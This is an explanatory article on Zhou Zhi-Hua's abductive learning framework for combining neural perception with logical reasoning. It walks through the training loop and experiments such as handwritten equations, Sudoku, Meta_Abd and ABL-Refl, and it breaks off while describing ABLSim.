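# Zhou Zhi-Hua's abductive learning framework for combining machine learning and logical reasoning

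## The problem abductive learning addresses and how it differs from other neuro-symbolic methods

Abductive learning (ABL) trains a model to recognise things, such as the digits in a photograph, when their labels are missing but logical rules about them are available. The model predicts the labels, logical reasoning corrects the predictions that break the rules, and the model trains again on the corrected labels. ABL belongs to neuro-symbolic AI, the family of methods that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Zhou Zhi-Hua of Nanjing University set out the framework in 2019 and developed it with Dai Wang-Zhou and others.

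### Raw data and written rules

A neural network learns from raw data such as pixels. In ordinary supervised learning, people supply many examples labeled with the right answer, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. This requires the error to change smoothly as the weights change. A written rule doesn't provide such an error, because an equation is either correct or incorrect, and that alone doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. *Knowledge-Enhanced Historical Document Segmentation and Recognition*, a 2024 application of ABL to old Chinese manuscripts, gives this mismatch as its reason for adopting the framework.

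Logic programs have the opposite limitation. Given a typical rule, such as "if A is the father of B, then A is a parent of B", and the fact that Adam is the father of Bob, a program concludes that Adam is a parent of Bob. The rule and the fact together *entail* the conclusion, meaning that it cannot be false if both are true. A program can reliably chain many such steps, but someone must first give it the fact about Adam and Bob in symbols, because it cannot use a photograph of them. In *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that real objects seldom "pre-announce their existence like the cast of a play".

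Joining the two kinds of system is also difficult because each depends on the other's output. Suppose the training data are photographed equations, each marked only as correct or incorrect. This mark is the target label, the observed outcome for the whole input. The concept labels, which identify the symbol in each small image, are not given. The perception model, which maps each image to a symbol, needs concept labels to train on. Logical reasoning could infer them from the target labels, but only if it starts with a reasonable reading of the images. In a 2019 conference paper, *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues consider a harder case, in which some of the rules are also missing. Bad perception then leads to bad rules, which lead to bad labels for the next round of training.

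### Deduction, induction and abduction

Abductive learning is named after abduction, one of three kinds of inference. Suppose that rain and sprinklers both wet the grass, and that wet grass wets the shoes of anyone who walks on it. Deduction derives consequences from rules and facts, such as concluding that the grass is wet because it rained. Induction infers a rule from many cases, such as concluding that rain wets grass because the grass was wet every morning after rain. Abduction infers facts that would explain an observation, such as concluding from wet shoes that the grass was probably wet, and so that it rained or somebody ran the sprinkler.

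ABLkit's *Abductive Learning*, a page in the documentation of a software toolkit for the framework, contrasts abduction with deduction. If *a* entails *b*, deduction concludes *b* from *a*, while abduction proposes *a* as an explanation of *b*. A deduction from true premises is always correct, but an abduced explanation can be wrong because *b* may have another explanation. For example, rain would explain someone's wet shoes, but they may have stepped in a puddle.

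Abductive logic programming, an older branch of logic programming on which ABL draws, makes the idea exact. It starts from a knowledge base *KB*, which holds the rules; a set *A* of "abducibles", the statements that the program may assume; and integrity constraints *IC*, which no explanation may violate. An explanation of an observation *O* is a set Δ of abducibles that meets these conditions, where ⊨ stands for "entails":

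- *KB* ∪ Δ ⊨ *O*
- *KB* ∪ Δ ⊨ *IC*
- *KB* ∪ Δ contains no contradiction

In the preprint's version of the wet-grass example, the abducibles are "it rained last night" and "the sprinkler was on", and a constraint prevents both from being true together. Wet shoes then have two acceptable explanations. Learning that it didn't rain would leave only the sprinkler, but without that information the logic provides no basis for choosing between them. In ABL, the observation is the target label and the abducibles are mainly the concept labels. Many sets of concept labels usually fit the target label, and the perception model's predictions help to choose among them.

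### Bowditch and the Maya numbers

Dai and Zhou's group took its model of this process from archaeology. In a 1910 book, the American scholar Charles P. Bowditch explained how he had read the numbers on stone tablets at Palenque, a ruined Maya city in Mexico. The carvers had drawn the numbers as heads of gods, in highly varied forms, but Bowditch knew a good deal about the calendar. The inscription starts from the mythical date of creation, adds a span of time, and ends with the resulting date in two other calendars, so in a correct reading the starting date plus the span must equal the final date.

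The calculation is awkward because the Maya counted in twenties, but their 360-day unit, the Tun, is only 18 times the 20-day Winal below it. The carvers had also drawn the units in an unfamiliar way on some of the tablets, so Bowditch had to infer from their positions that they were the usual ones.

He recognised several of the number glyphs early on, and established that the first number of the span and the number in the closing date were the same sign. From his experience of Maya dates he first read that sign as 9. The calculation ruled this out. With the remaining numbers as he finally read them, a 9 makes the span 1,427,480 days, which leads from the creation date to a day called 6 Ahau, whereas the repeated sign would require 9 Ahau. As Dai and colleagues recount it in the preprint, Bowditch then tried numbers whose glyphs looked similar. Reading the sign as 1 gives a span written 1.18.5.4.0:

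1 × 144,000 + 18 × 7,200 + 5 × 360 + 4 × 20 + 0 = 275,480 days

Counting that far from creation gives 1 Ahau 13 Mac, which matches the tablet. A 1 in the first position was very unusual, and Bowditch accepted it only because later passages of the same inscription confirmed it.

Bowditch's decipherment resembles ABL in two ways. He had no labelled set of glyphs, so he used arithmetic instead of labels to check his readings. When a sum failed, he knew that some reading was wrong but not which one, so he had to guess where the mistake lay, as an ABL system does. The analogy is imperfect because Bowditch could already read some of the glyphs, while an untrained network can read none.

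### From the 2017 paper to Zhou's framework

Dai and Zhou (2017) made a first, narrower attempt at this in *Combining Logical Abduction and Statistical Induction*. Their method, LASIN, finds the basic components of handwriting. It uses abduction to generate hypotheses from logical formulas, then uses those hypotheses to constrain a statistical learner working on the raw images. Features learned this way worked better for classification than features learned from raw data alone. But LASIN depends on complete and correct rules, as the group pointed out a year later, and few real bodies of knowledge provide them.

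The February 2018 preprint dropped the requirement that the rules be complete. It introduced the name "abductive learning" and a system, the Neural-Logical Machine, that learns to read symbols and works out missing rules at the same time. The authors tested it on handwritten equations as a stand-in for Maya glyphs.

Zhou then presented the framework in a sole-authored paper, *Abductive learning* (2019), published in *Science China Information Sciences*. Its subtitle gives the aim as "towards bridging machine learning and logical reasoning". The paper cites both earlier papers and Zhou's survey of weakly supervised learning, the study of training with incomplete or unreliable labels. From the machine learning side, ABL can fairly be described as a form of weakly supervised learning. Later work from the group, such as *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (Jia, Han and colleagues,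 2025), credits Zhou with first proposing the concept.

In the conference paper of the same year, Zhou and his co-authors set out the position more fully, arguing that most earlier attempts sacrificed either learning or reasoning to the other. Probabilistic logic programming, which attaches probabilities to logical statements, keeps the logic but usually needs somebody to turn the raw data into symbols first. Zhou and Jia and colleagues later called this pattern "heavy-reasoning light-learning". Neural networks that imitate symbolic computation keep the learning, but few of them can carry out full logical inference. ABL is meant to keep both intact and have each improve the other. Zhou and Yu-Xuan Huang describe this arrangement as a balanced loop in a 2022 handbook chapter, which ABLkit lists as a second standard reference.

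### The alternatives

Abductive learning keeps machine learning and logical reasoning separate. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2021) observe in *Abductive Learning with Ground Knowledge Base* that most other neuro-symbolic methods instead build one continuous pipeline, recasting the logic as part of a neural network or statistical model. In a simple task, a system sees two images of handwritten digits and is told only that the digits add up to 5. Six pairs fit, from 0 and 5 to 5 and 0. These pairs form the candidate set, the assignments of concept labels that agree with both the rules and the target label.

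*Semantic loss* turns logic into a penalty. It adds up the probability that the network gives to the six pairs and penalises the network when the total is low. The penalty changes smoothly, so ordinary training can reduce it without an outside search. Computing the total can be slow when the rules are complicated, and a network that finishes training with a small penalty may still break the rule on a new input.

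*Logic Tensor Networks* avoids the large sum by giving statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and replacing "and" and "or" with arithmetic. This takes little computation and handles large sets of rules, but the arithmetic doesn't behave quite like logic. For example, if "and" means multiplication, joining a statement that is true to degree 0.8 to itself with "and" gives 0.64 rather than 0.8.

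**Probabilistic logic over the network's outputs.** DeepProbLog treats those outputs as the probabilities of facts in a logic program. On the digit task, it finds every way of proving that the sum is 5 and adds up their probabilities, which gives the same total as semantic loss. Unlike with semantic loss, however, the user writes a program and can query it in other ways after training. The method also weighs all six pairs in proportion to their likelihood rather than choosing one. The number of possible digit combinations grows exponentially with the number of images, from 100 for two images to ten billion for ten. Bookkeeping techniques avoid listing them all in many problems, but Jia and colleagues identify exponential growth in computation as the method's main weakness.

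SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and colleagues published in 2019, builds an approximate solver for logical constraints into a neural network as a layer. The layer learns constraints from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules of addition, which is an advantage when no one knows the rules. However, it learns them as a table of numerical weights that people cannot easily read or check, and that are not guaranteed to match the true rule.

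In the digit task, if ABL's perception model reads the images as 3 and 3, the logic program finds that they add up to 6 instead of 5 and searches for a nearby pair that works, perhaps 3 and 2. The model then trains on that pair as if it were the truth. Because the logic never has to be differentiable, ABL can use any existing solver unmodified, and the logic can include recursive rules, which define a thing partly in terms of itself. Dai and colleagues present this in their 2019 conference paper as the main advantage over methods that relax logic into a continuous form.

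The same choice has drawbacks. No gradient passes from the rules back to the network, so the system must find its corrections by trial and error, with many calls to the logic program in each round of training. ABL also commits to a single correction. If the digits were really 2 and 3, the network has trained on two false labels, whereas DeepProbLog would have kept the true pair among the candidates. Nor does ABL escape exponential growth. *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (Dai and Muggleton, 2020) locates that growth at the interface between perception and reasoning, which exists in every method that separates the two. At that interface, the network lacks labels and the logic lacks accurate facts.

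Much of the published criticism of the alternatives comes from ABL's own developers. For a task with only two digits, the probabilistic methods seem better because they are exact, computationally manageable and less likely to get stuck on a mistake. The argument for ABL gets stronger as the rules become harder to express as a sum or a smooth function.

### The 2019 premise and what has changed

Both the preprint and the conference paper motivated ABL partly by claiming that "full logical reasoning ability is still missing" from neural networks. They cited the trouble that language systems of the time had with reading comprehension. The claim no longer holds. AI systems built on neural networks now write long proofs that solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and programs called proof checkers confirm these proofs by mechanically verifying every step.

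In the lecture slides *An Introduction to Abductive Learning*, Dai (2025) accordingly counts language models that reason step by step as another way of combining learning with reasoning. Dai still faults large models for lacking robustness, with examples such as a chatbot that miscounts the words in its own reply, though such examples date quickly. The success in mathematics does not show that discrete logic has become unnecessary, because a network proposes the proof but a conventional program checks whether it is valid, and nobody has had to make that program differentiable. This supports ABL's decision to leave the logic unchanged, but not its particular use of abduction, since a proof checker accepts or rejects proofs and does not supply corrected labels.

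Two of the original reasons for ABL hold regardless of what networks can do, and the first is control over outputs. A hospital or a court may want results that obey a rule it has written down, and a network that reasons well most of the time can't guarantee that. ABL guarantees it for the labels that reasoning has corrected. The trained perception model can still break a rule on new inputs unless the system also checks its predictions against the knowledge base.

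The other reason is the shortage of labels. Nobody has a large labelled collection of undeciphered glyphs, and in many specialised fields the experts have little time to label data but can state what they know as rules. Dai's table comparing the two approaches shows that neural methods need many examples and little prior knowledge, while symbolic methods need the reverse. ABL therefore shifts the work from labelling data to writing rules, but Yang, Shao and colleagues, including Dai and Zhou, warn in *Safe Abductive Learning in the Presence of Inaccurate Rules* that performance drops seriously when some of the rules are wrong.

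## The training loop step by step and the first experiments

The 2019 conference paper by Dai, Xu, Yu and Zhou formalized abductive learning and tested it on handwritten equations and pictures of chessboards.

### What the system has to find

In the formulation of Dai and colleagues, the training data are pairs (*x*, *y*). In the equation task, *x* is a row of small images and *y* is the target label, correct or incorrect. The system also receives a knowledge base *B*. It must find a perception model *p*, which turns the images into symbols *p*(*x*), and a set Δ of rules missing from *B*. For every training pair, the following should hold:

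*B* ∪ Δ ∪ *p*(*x*) ⊨ *y*

In words, the supplied rules, the learned rules and the symbols that the model reads in the images should together entail the target label.

For the equations, *B* specifies that every example has the form X+Y=Z, that X, Y and Z are strings of 0s and 1s, and that calculation runs digit by digit from the right, carrying where necessary. It leaves out the results of 0+0, 0+1 and 1+1, which make up Δ. Since 1+1 is 10 in ordinary binary addition but 0 in the logical operation "exclusive or", the system has to work out from the data which operation the equations use.

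The system can't learn either *p* or Δ first, because it must know which images show a 1 to discover what 1+1 makes, and it needs the calculation rules to label those images. ABL therefore alternates between the two, each time using the logic to revise a few of the network's readings.

### One round of training

A round has five steps:

1. The perception model predicts a symbol for each image. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
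2. A logic program looks for rules Δ under which the pseudo-labels entail the target labels.
3. If it finds none, a search procedure picks at most *M* pseudo-labels that are probably wrong and blanks them out.
4. The logic program abduces symbols for the blanks, together with rules Δ, so that the completed equations fit their target labels.
5. The perception model trains on the completed equations. Their symbols are the revised labels, and training treats them as true.

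Suppose an untrained network reads a correct equation of five symbols as [1,1,1,1,1]. This cannot be an equation because it contains neither "+" nor "=". The search procedure blanks out the second and fourth symbols, which gives [1,_,1,_,1]. The Prolog logic program then returns [1,+,1,=,1] and the rule that 1+1 makes 1.

That rule is false in binary addition, and the three remaining 1s may be misreadings too. But the two new labels must be right, because each number in a five-symbol equation can have only one digit, which puts "+" second and "=" fourth. The network can start to tell the operators from the digits while the rules are still wrong. With six symbols there are three possible arrangements, which helps explain why the group started training on easier examples, as Dai and colleagues describe in the 2018 preprint.

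The limit *M* keeps the logical reasoning tied to the images. If the system could blank out every pseudo-label, abduction would always succeed, because it could produce equations that fit the target labels regardless of the network's predictions. The search would also be exponentially larger. The preprint set the limit at two symbols, just enough to turn a row of 1s into an equation. A later version of the task, ABLkit's *Handwritten Equation Decipherment (HED)*, raises the limit to ten and pretrains the network before the loop begins.

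Like Bowditch, the system has to guess which symbols it misread. The 2019 version does this with RACOS, a gradient-free optimiser. RACOS tries sets of positions where the symbols may be wrong and scores each set by how many equations the logic program can explain once those symbols are revised. It then learns to separate good sets from bad ones and samples its next attempts from the promising region.

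Testing each choice on all the training data would take too long, so each round uses a small sample, only 5 to 10 equations in the preprint. A sample can produce incomplete rules. For example, 1+10=11 and 11+100=111 both follow from the single rule that 1+0 makes 1, so a system given only these would learn nothing about 1+1. Dai and colleagues therefore kept many rule sets, 50 in the conference paper. To judge a new equation, the finished system checks it against all 50 and passes the yes-or-no answers to a small neural network, which makes the final decision. This tolerates some bad rule sets, but makes the final answer a statistical judgement rather than a proof.

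### Two versions of the objective

The training objective in the 2019 paper is to find the *p* and Δ that maximise the number of training examples explained, measured as the size of the largest subset in which every example satisfies the entailment condition above. The network's confidence in its readings isn't part of this count. Perception influences the result only through the limit *M*, which keeps the revised labels close to the pseudo-labels.

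Later work usually supplies a complete knowledge base, drops the search for Δ and corrects each example separately. This is the standard loop in ABLkit's *Learn the Basics*. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Abductive Learning*, split the correction into two steps. Abduction first finds the candidate set, written here with *z* for a full assignment of concept labels to the images:

S = { *z* : *z* ∧ *KB* ⊨ *y* }

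Selection then takes the member of S that the perception model finds most probable, by minimising

1 − *p*₁(*z*₁) × *p*₂(*z*₂) × … × *p*ₘ(*z*ₘ)

where *p*ᵢ(*zᵢ*) is the probability that the model gives to label *zᵢ* for image *i*, and *m* is the number of images. This choice is the later form of consistency optimisation, the search for the correction that best agrees with both the rules and the model.

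In a small example from ABLkit's *Reasoning part*, two images show digits that add up to 8, but the model has labelled both as 1. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, but if only one label may change, the choice is between [1,7] and [7,1]. Suppose the model gives the first image a 99% chance of being a 1 and a 1% chance of being a 7, and gives every digit a 10% chance for the second. The product is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for [1,7] and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for [7,1], so the system picks [1,7]. The two would tie under the 2019 objective, since each explains the example. A strict limit on changes can also rule out every correction. If the digits added up to 11, no single change to [1,1] would work, because the other digit would have to be 10.

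The later objective uses more of what the network has learned, but it also relies on the network while its predictions are still poor. Hu and colleagues point out that the candidate set is often large. For two two-digit numbers that add up to 86, it has 87 members, only one of which is correct. If the system picks a wrong one, it trains on false labels, which may make the same mistake more likely in the next round.

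A third version uses every candidate instead of choosing one, weighting each by its probability and training on the weighted labels. In the example above, the second image would get the label 7 with weight 0.99 and the label 1 with weight 0.01. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) analyses a simplified form of this method and shows that its updates follow the gradient of semantic loss. Even with weighting, the network can still learn wrong concepts that fit the rules.

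### The equation experiment

Dai and colleagues built two sets of equations with the same logical structure. One used handwritten 0s, 1s, plus signs and equals signs. The other replaced these with four characters picked at random from a collection of the world's alphabets, so that the symbols gave no hint of their meaning. The equations were 5 to 26 symbols long, with 300 training examples of each length, or 6,600 in total. A second version of ABL trained only on the 1,200 equations of 5 to 8 symbols. The test equations used images that had not appeared in training.

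There are 24 ways to match the network's four output classes to the four symbols. The paper gives 64 possible sets of calculation rules, which corresponds to four possible results for each of the three missing sums. That makes 24 × 64 = 1,536 combinations, before counting any revisions to the pseudo-labels. Although a computer can easily list them all, identifying the right one is difficult while the network is misreading the images.

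The comparison systems were three neural networks of the time:

- a bidirectional LSTM, which processes a sequence in both directions
- a Transformer, the design behind today's language models
- a Differentiable Neural Computer, which adds an external memory to a network

All three processed the images with the same kind of convolutional neural network (CNN) as ABL and trained on the full range of lengths. Each experiment was run ten times.

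ABL did clearly better on both sets. The networks' accuracy fell quickly towards chance as the equations got longer, although they had trained on equations of every length in the test. ABL's accuracy fell much less, and the version trained only on short equations did about as well as the version trained on all of them. In the preprint, an earlier system trained on equations of 5 to 8 symbols stayed above 80% accuracy up to length 26. One would expect this if the system had learned the calculation rules, because a rule for adding two digits applies equally to long and short numbers. The CNN's accuracy on single symbols also rose during training, though it never received a true label for any of them.

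Forty human volunteers took a simplified version of the test. They received hints about digit-by-digit calculation but not the rules, and saw five correct and five incorrect equations of 5 to 14 symbols. They scored below ABL and did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar symbols. The volunteers said they could tell the symbols apart easily, and the researchers concluded that people are worse than machines at checking whether a set of rules is consistent. The comparison is loose, since the volunteers had ten examples and ABL had at least 1,200.

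### Transfer and the chessboard test

Because perception and rules are separate parts, either can be reused in a new task. Dai and colleagues first took the CNN that had learned to read ordinary digits in the addition task and used it on "exclusive or" equations written with the same digits. They then took the rules and the final decision network from the equations with random characters and used them on equations with ordinary digits, where the system only had to learn perception. In both cases the system reached about the same final accuracy as one trained from scratch, but much faster.

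The two tests also suggest that perception is harder to learn than the rules. Learning perception with the rules already in place took considerably more training than learning the rules with perception already in place. The calculation rules come from a short list of possibilities, whereas the CNN has to learn the appearance of every symbol from indirect evidence.

The last experiment used pictures of chessboards from 2×2 to 10×10 squares. Handwritten digits stood for the pieces, with 6 for a castle, 8 for a bishop and 9 for a queen, and the target label recorded whether the position was valid, meaning free of conflicts between pieces. ABL received the rules for how the pieces move and had to learn to recognise the pieces. ABL was tested with three logic systems.

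| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ABL with abductive logic programming | 0.976 ± 0.008 |
| ABL with Constraint Handling Rules | 0.979 ± 0.007 |
| ABL with a finite-domain constraint solver | 0.981 ± 0.006 |
| CNN | 0.736 ± 0.016 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.513 ± 0.013 |

The three ABL versions use different solvers, but the differences in their results are within the spread. This supports the claim that ABL can use an existing solver as it is.

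### How fair the comparison was

In all of these tests, ABL was given knowledge that the other systems lacked. In the equation task, it had the form X+Y=Z and the whole procedure for carrying. In the chess task, it had all the rules, so it only had to distinguish three kinds of piece and an empty square, while the CNN had to learn from examples how a bishop moves. The gap of about 24 percentage points between them therefore mostly reflects the benefit of having the rules of chess and being able to use them.

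In ABL's defence, it was designed to accept written rules, which an ordinary CNN or LSTM has no obvious way to do. Other neuro-symbolic methods would therefore have been more informative comparisons, but the 2019 experiments included none. In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one reviewer raised a related point, finding the difference from DeepProbLog "not entirely clear" because both systems depend on rules that somebody has supplied.

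The baselines date from 2019 and were trained from scratch on a few thousand equations, so the results don't show how ABL compares with current models, which can read digits and do arithmetic before any task-specific training.

Another reviewer objected that the system learned only specific facts, such as what 1+1 makes, and no general rules. People had to write the rest of the knowledge base by hand so that these few facts would complete it. A third reviewer had assumed from the main text that operations such as "exclusive or" were supplied, and was more impressed after seeing in the supplementary material that the system had learned them. Both descriptions are accurate. The system discovered which operation it was dealing with, but only by filling in a short table inside a procedure that people had written. All three reviewers recommended acceptance or scored the paper favourably, while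 the summary decision from NeurIPS mentioned the "toy-ish nature of the experiments".

### Learning general rules with Meta_Abd

The third reviewer had also asked what would happen if ABL used a stronger rule learner such as Metagol, which learns general logical rules from examples. Dai and Muggleton built a system of this kind, Meta_Abd. It trains a network from scratch while learning a short logic program, which may be recursive.

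Suppose that three images come with the number 6. If they show 1, 2 and 3, the unknown program could add the digits or multiply them, because both give 6. If the network misreads the first digit as 2, a program that multiplies only the last two digits also fits. The system therefore has to judge the program *H* and the concept labels *z* together. It considers only combinations that entail the target label, and scores each of them as

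score(*H*, *z*) = *P*(*H* | *B*) × *P*(*z* | *x*)

The first factor is higher for shorter programs and drops to a quarter when the length doubles. The second is the probability that the network assigns to the labels. Each round finds the combination with the highest score and then trains the network on that combination's labels.

Trying every possible reading of the images and looking for a program to fit each one would take far too long. Meta_Abd instead proposes a program first and runs it on digits that it doesn't yet know. If the program adds up a list and four images have the total 15, the run produces these constraints:

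- first digit + second digit = *a*
- *a* + third digit = *b*
- *b* + fourth digit = 15

A constraint solver then finds the readings that satisfy the constraints, and the system discards the rest. If three digits add up to 6, for example, none can be greater than 6, and if the network is confident that two of them are 2 and 3, the last must be 1. Abduction here narrows down the possible labels, and the system then uses the network's probabilities to choose among those that remain.

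In one experiment, the system trained on 3,000 rows of two to five handwritten digits, each labelled only with its total. It started with a few basic operations, including adding two numbers, multiplying them and testing whether they are equal. It had to learn to replace the first two numbers in the list with their sum and repeat this until one number was left. The test rows had up to 100 digits. The table gives the average error in the total. NAC is a type of network cell designed for arithmetic, and "head start" means that the network first trained on one labelled image of each digit.

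| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 15.30 | 44.31 | 449.83 |
| LSTM with NAC | 6.05 | 29.87 | 435.41 |
| LSTM with NAC and head start | 0.87 | 21.17 | 426.07 |
| Meta_Abd | 0.51 | 1.30 | 6.59 |
| Meta_Abd with head start | 0.26 | 0.68 | 4.71 |

A hundred random digits add up to about 450 on average, so the plain LSTM did no better on the longest rows than a system that always answers zero. Meta_Abd recognised 95.27% of single digits, or 98.11% with the head start. The head start helped because the method can get stuck on a poor combination of program and labels early in training. A correct program for adding a list works at any length, so Meta_Abd's remaining error comes from misread digits.

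This experiment did include a neuro-symbolic rival, DeepProbLog. It was given the correct program and only had to learn the digits, but it had not finished training after 72 hours. It finished on a similar task with products, where it recognised 93.64% of digits, against 97.73% for Meta_Abd. These results are stronger evidence for ABL than the 2019 comparison, since the rival was given more knowledge than ABL. They mainly show an advantage in computing time on tasks where a recursive program creates a very large number of possibilities.

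Meta_Abd's set of basic facts is fixed in advance, as Huang, Dai and colleagues noted in 2023 in *Enabling Knowledge Refinement upon New Concepts in Abductive Learning*, so people still have to choose those facts. The researchers' system, ABLnc, can add a concept that the knowledge base lacks, such as a new digit, and repair any rules that conflict with it. For example, ABLnc may have a rule for lists of even numbers and then learn one for lists of multiples of three. The list [6, 6] fits both, so ABLnc narrows the older rule to exclude such lists.

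Other researchers have since pursued the same aim by different means. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming* (2025), a language model that can process images proposes the initial facts and the likely shape of the rules. A logic system then corrects the facts and derives the rules. *XLOG* (2026) describes a system that learns to recognise events in surveillance video. Earlier rule learners on this benchmark used a hand-chosen distance threshold to decide whether two people were close together. XLOG instead trains a small network to judge closeness, without closeness labels, while it learns the rules that depend on that judgement. Unlike Meta_Abd, it does both by gradient descent, so rule search and network training form a single process.

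## The cost of correcting labels and the practical applications

### Why the search is slow

The original version of ABL spends most of its computing time searching for the pseudo-labels that are wrong. It can keep each one or blank it out, so *n* pseudo-labels give 2ⁿ possible choices. That is 32 for a five-symbol equation, about 67 million for a 26-symbol equation, and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ for the 81 squares of a Sudoku grid. To test a choice, the system has to call the logic solver to see whether it can fill the blanks.

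Jia and colleagues write the time for one round as

*T*(total) = *T*(network) + number of calls × *T*(one call)

A call to the knowledge base usually takes much longer than the network's part of the round, and earlier search methods often made hundreds of calls per round, so speeding up the network saves little time. Limiting the number of revisions, as the 2019 system did, helps only while the limit is low. With 26 symbols, there are 352 ways to blank out at most two, but about 11 million to blank out at most ten.

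RACOS avoids trying every choice, but it still needs many more samples as *n* grows. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2024) write in *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* that this usually limited earlier versions of ABL to problems with fewer than ten outputs. The 2019 equations, with up to 26 symbols, were an exception.

### Abductive Reflection

Hu and colleagues' method, ABL-Refl, trains the network to detect errors in its own output. The main body of the network turns the input into numerical features and passes them to two output layers. One predicts a symbol for each position, and the other, called the reflection layer, outputs a 1 where it predicts an error and a 0 elsewhere. The system erases the flagged symbols and fills the gaps with a single call to the solver, regardless of the number of positions.

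Nobody tells the reflection layer which symbols are wrong. Training instead rewards it for making the output more consistent with the knowledge base:

reward = consistency after erasing − consistency before erasing

For Sudoku, the consistency score gives one point for each row, column and 3×3 box without a repeated digit, and ten more if the whole board is free of conflicts. If the network has put two 7s in one row, erasing either of them clears the row, but the wrong 7 will usually clash with another 7 in its column too, so erasing that one raises the score more. Because the score changes in jumps, it provides no gradient, so the researchers use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples outputs and makes the ones with high rewards more likely.

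Erasing the whole board would remove every conflict, but would leave the solver with all the work. A second term discourages this:

penalty = max(0, *C* − *k*)²

Here *k* is the share of symbols that the reflection layer keeps, and *C* is the target share, which the researchers set at 0.8. The penalty is 0.01 if the layer keeps 70% of the symbols and zero if it keeps 80% or more.

Neither term uses labels, so the reflection layer can learn from unlabelled examples. The layer that predicts the symbols also trains on labelled data, such as solved boards in the Sudoku experiment. ABL-Refl therefore relaxes ABL's original premise that labels for individual symbols are missing.

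### Sudoku with and without the network

Hu and colleagues trained ABL-Refl on 20,000 Sudoku boards and tested it on 1,000, counting a board as solved only if every digit was right. They compared it with SATNet, with a neural network called RRN, and with CL-STE, which adds the rules of Sudoku to RRN's training as a penalty. The last row of the table gives the results for ABL-Refl's network without the solver.

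| Method | Boards solved | Training time (minutes) | Test time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL-Refl | 97.4% | 109.8 | 0.22 |
| CL-STE | 76.5% | 173.6 | 0.19 |
| SATNet | 74.1% | 140.3 | 0.11 |
| RRN | 73.1% | 114.8 | 0.19 |
| Network alone | 55.6% | 29.7 | 0.02 |

ABL-Refl still solved 94.7% of boards when only 2,000 of the 20,000 training boards had labels. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that its lead comes mainly from correcting the network's answers at test time. None of the rival methods can call a conventional solver then, so the comparison largely measures the benefit of having one.

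When the puzzle comes as typed digits, the network is hardly needed. MiniSAT, the solver in this experiment, solved every board on its own in 0.227 seconds, against 0.217 seconds for ABL-Refl, a difference well within the spread of the measurements. Lowering *C* to 0.7 raised ABL-Refl's accuracy to 99.1%, but ABL-Refl then took 0.239 seconds, longer than MiniSAT alone. The method saves substantial time when the solver is slow. A Prolog constraint solver took 105.8 seconds by itself, and ABL-Refl cut this to 31.9 seconds but failed on 2.6% of the boards.

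The network is more useful when the puzzle is a set of 81 handwritten images, with a 0 for each empty square. Hu and colleagues first tried reading the images with a trained digit classifier and passing the result to the solver. This solved only 67.8% of boards, although the classifier was 99.6% accurate on single digits. At that rate it would read all 81 images correctly on about 72% of boards, and one misread digit often leaves the solver with no solution. ABL-Refl can erase a suspicious digit before the board reaches the solver. It solved 77.8% of boards, or 93.5% when its image network was first trained on unlabelled images, while SATNet solved 63.5%.

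The researchers also used this task to compare ways of finding the errors. The original ABL search, which they estimate could need more than a billion queries per board, had not finished after an hour. A simpler method, which erases the 20% of symbols the network is least confident about, solved 64.3% of boards. It caught 82.6% of the errors, while the reflection layer caught 99.0% of them.

One example suggests why confidence is a poor guide. The network wrongly filled a square that should have held a 4, and its confidence also dropped in another square of the same 3×3 box, which correctly held a 7. Some of the training boards had a 4 and a 7 in those positions, so the network had probably learned a connection that has nothing to do with the rules. The reflection layer mostly flagged digits that actually clashed. But it can still miss an error, and the solver must then work around a false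 digit, so a single call to the solver doesn't guarantee an answer that obeys the rules.

Hu and colleagues also tested ABL-Refl on graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The task was to find the largest group in which every point is joined to every other. Across four data sets, the groups that ABL-Refl found averaged 98% to 99% of the maximum size, compared with 85% to 96% for the better of two neural methods. The knowledge base contains only the definition of such a group, and the solver is Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. The paper gives no result for Gurobi alone, so it remains unclear how much the network adds on graphs, a question that also arose for Sudoku.

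### Ranked guesses and similar images

ABL-Refl makes one guess about where the errors are, while Probabilistic Symbol Perception, the method of Jia and colleagues, makes several and tries the most likely first. It uses a small second network that takes the perception model's probabilities for the whole sequence as input and estimates how likely each symbol is to be wrong.

Suppose the estimated probabilities of error for three symbols are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The most probable case is that only the third is wrong, at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. The case with no errors is next, at 0.288, followed by the case where the second and third are both wrong, at 0.108. The algorithm can produce the most probable cases in order without listing all 2ⁿ cases for n symbols, because each new case differs from an earlier one by a single change. After the knowledge base has tested these cases, the second network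 trains on the best one, which improves its later guesses.

Jia and colleagues allowed every method only five calls to the knowledge base per round. On equations with handwritten binary digits, their method reached 96.67% accuracy, compared with 61.22% for RACOS. Its advantage was much smaller on the other two sets of equations. On one of these, it scored 72.00% and ABL-Refl scored 71.33%. The equations had at most ten symbols, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on long inputs.

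After finding which labels are wrong, abductive learning still has to choose their replacements. The network's confidence helps little with this choice early in training. In *Fast Abductive Learning by Similarity-based Consistency Optimization*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, Huang, Dai and colleagues proposed using the images themselves. Their method, ABLSim, assumes that images of the same thing look alike.

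In one of their tasks, photographs stand for digits. An aeroplane means 1, a car means 2 and a dog means 9. Suppose the network reads the correct equation 2+9=11 as 2+9=10. Changing one digit could give 1+9=10, 2+8=10 or 2+9=11. The last two photographs both show aeroplanes and resemble each other more than any other pair, which favours 2+9=11. ABLSim scores each candidate by averaging the following quantity over all the images:

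distance to images with different labels − distance to images with the same label

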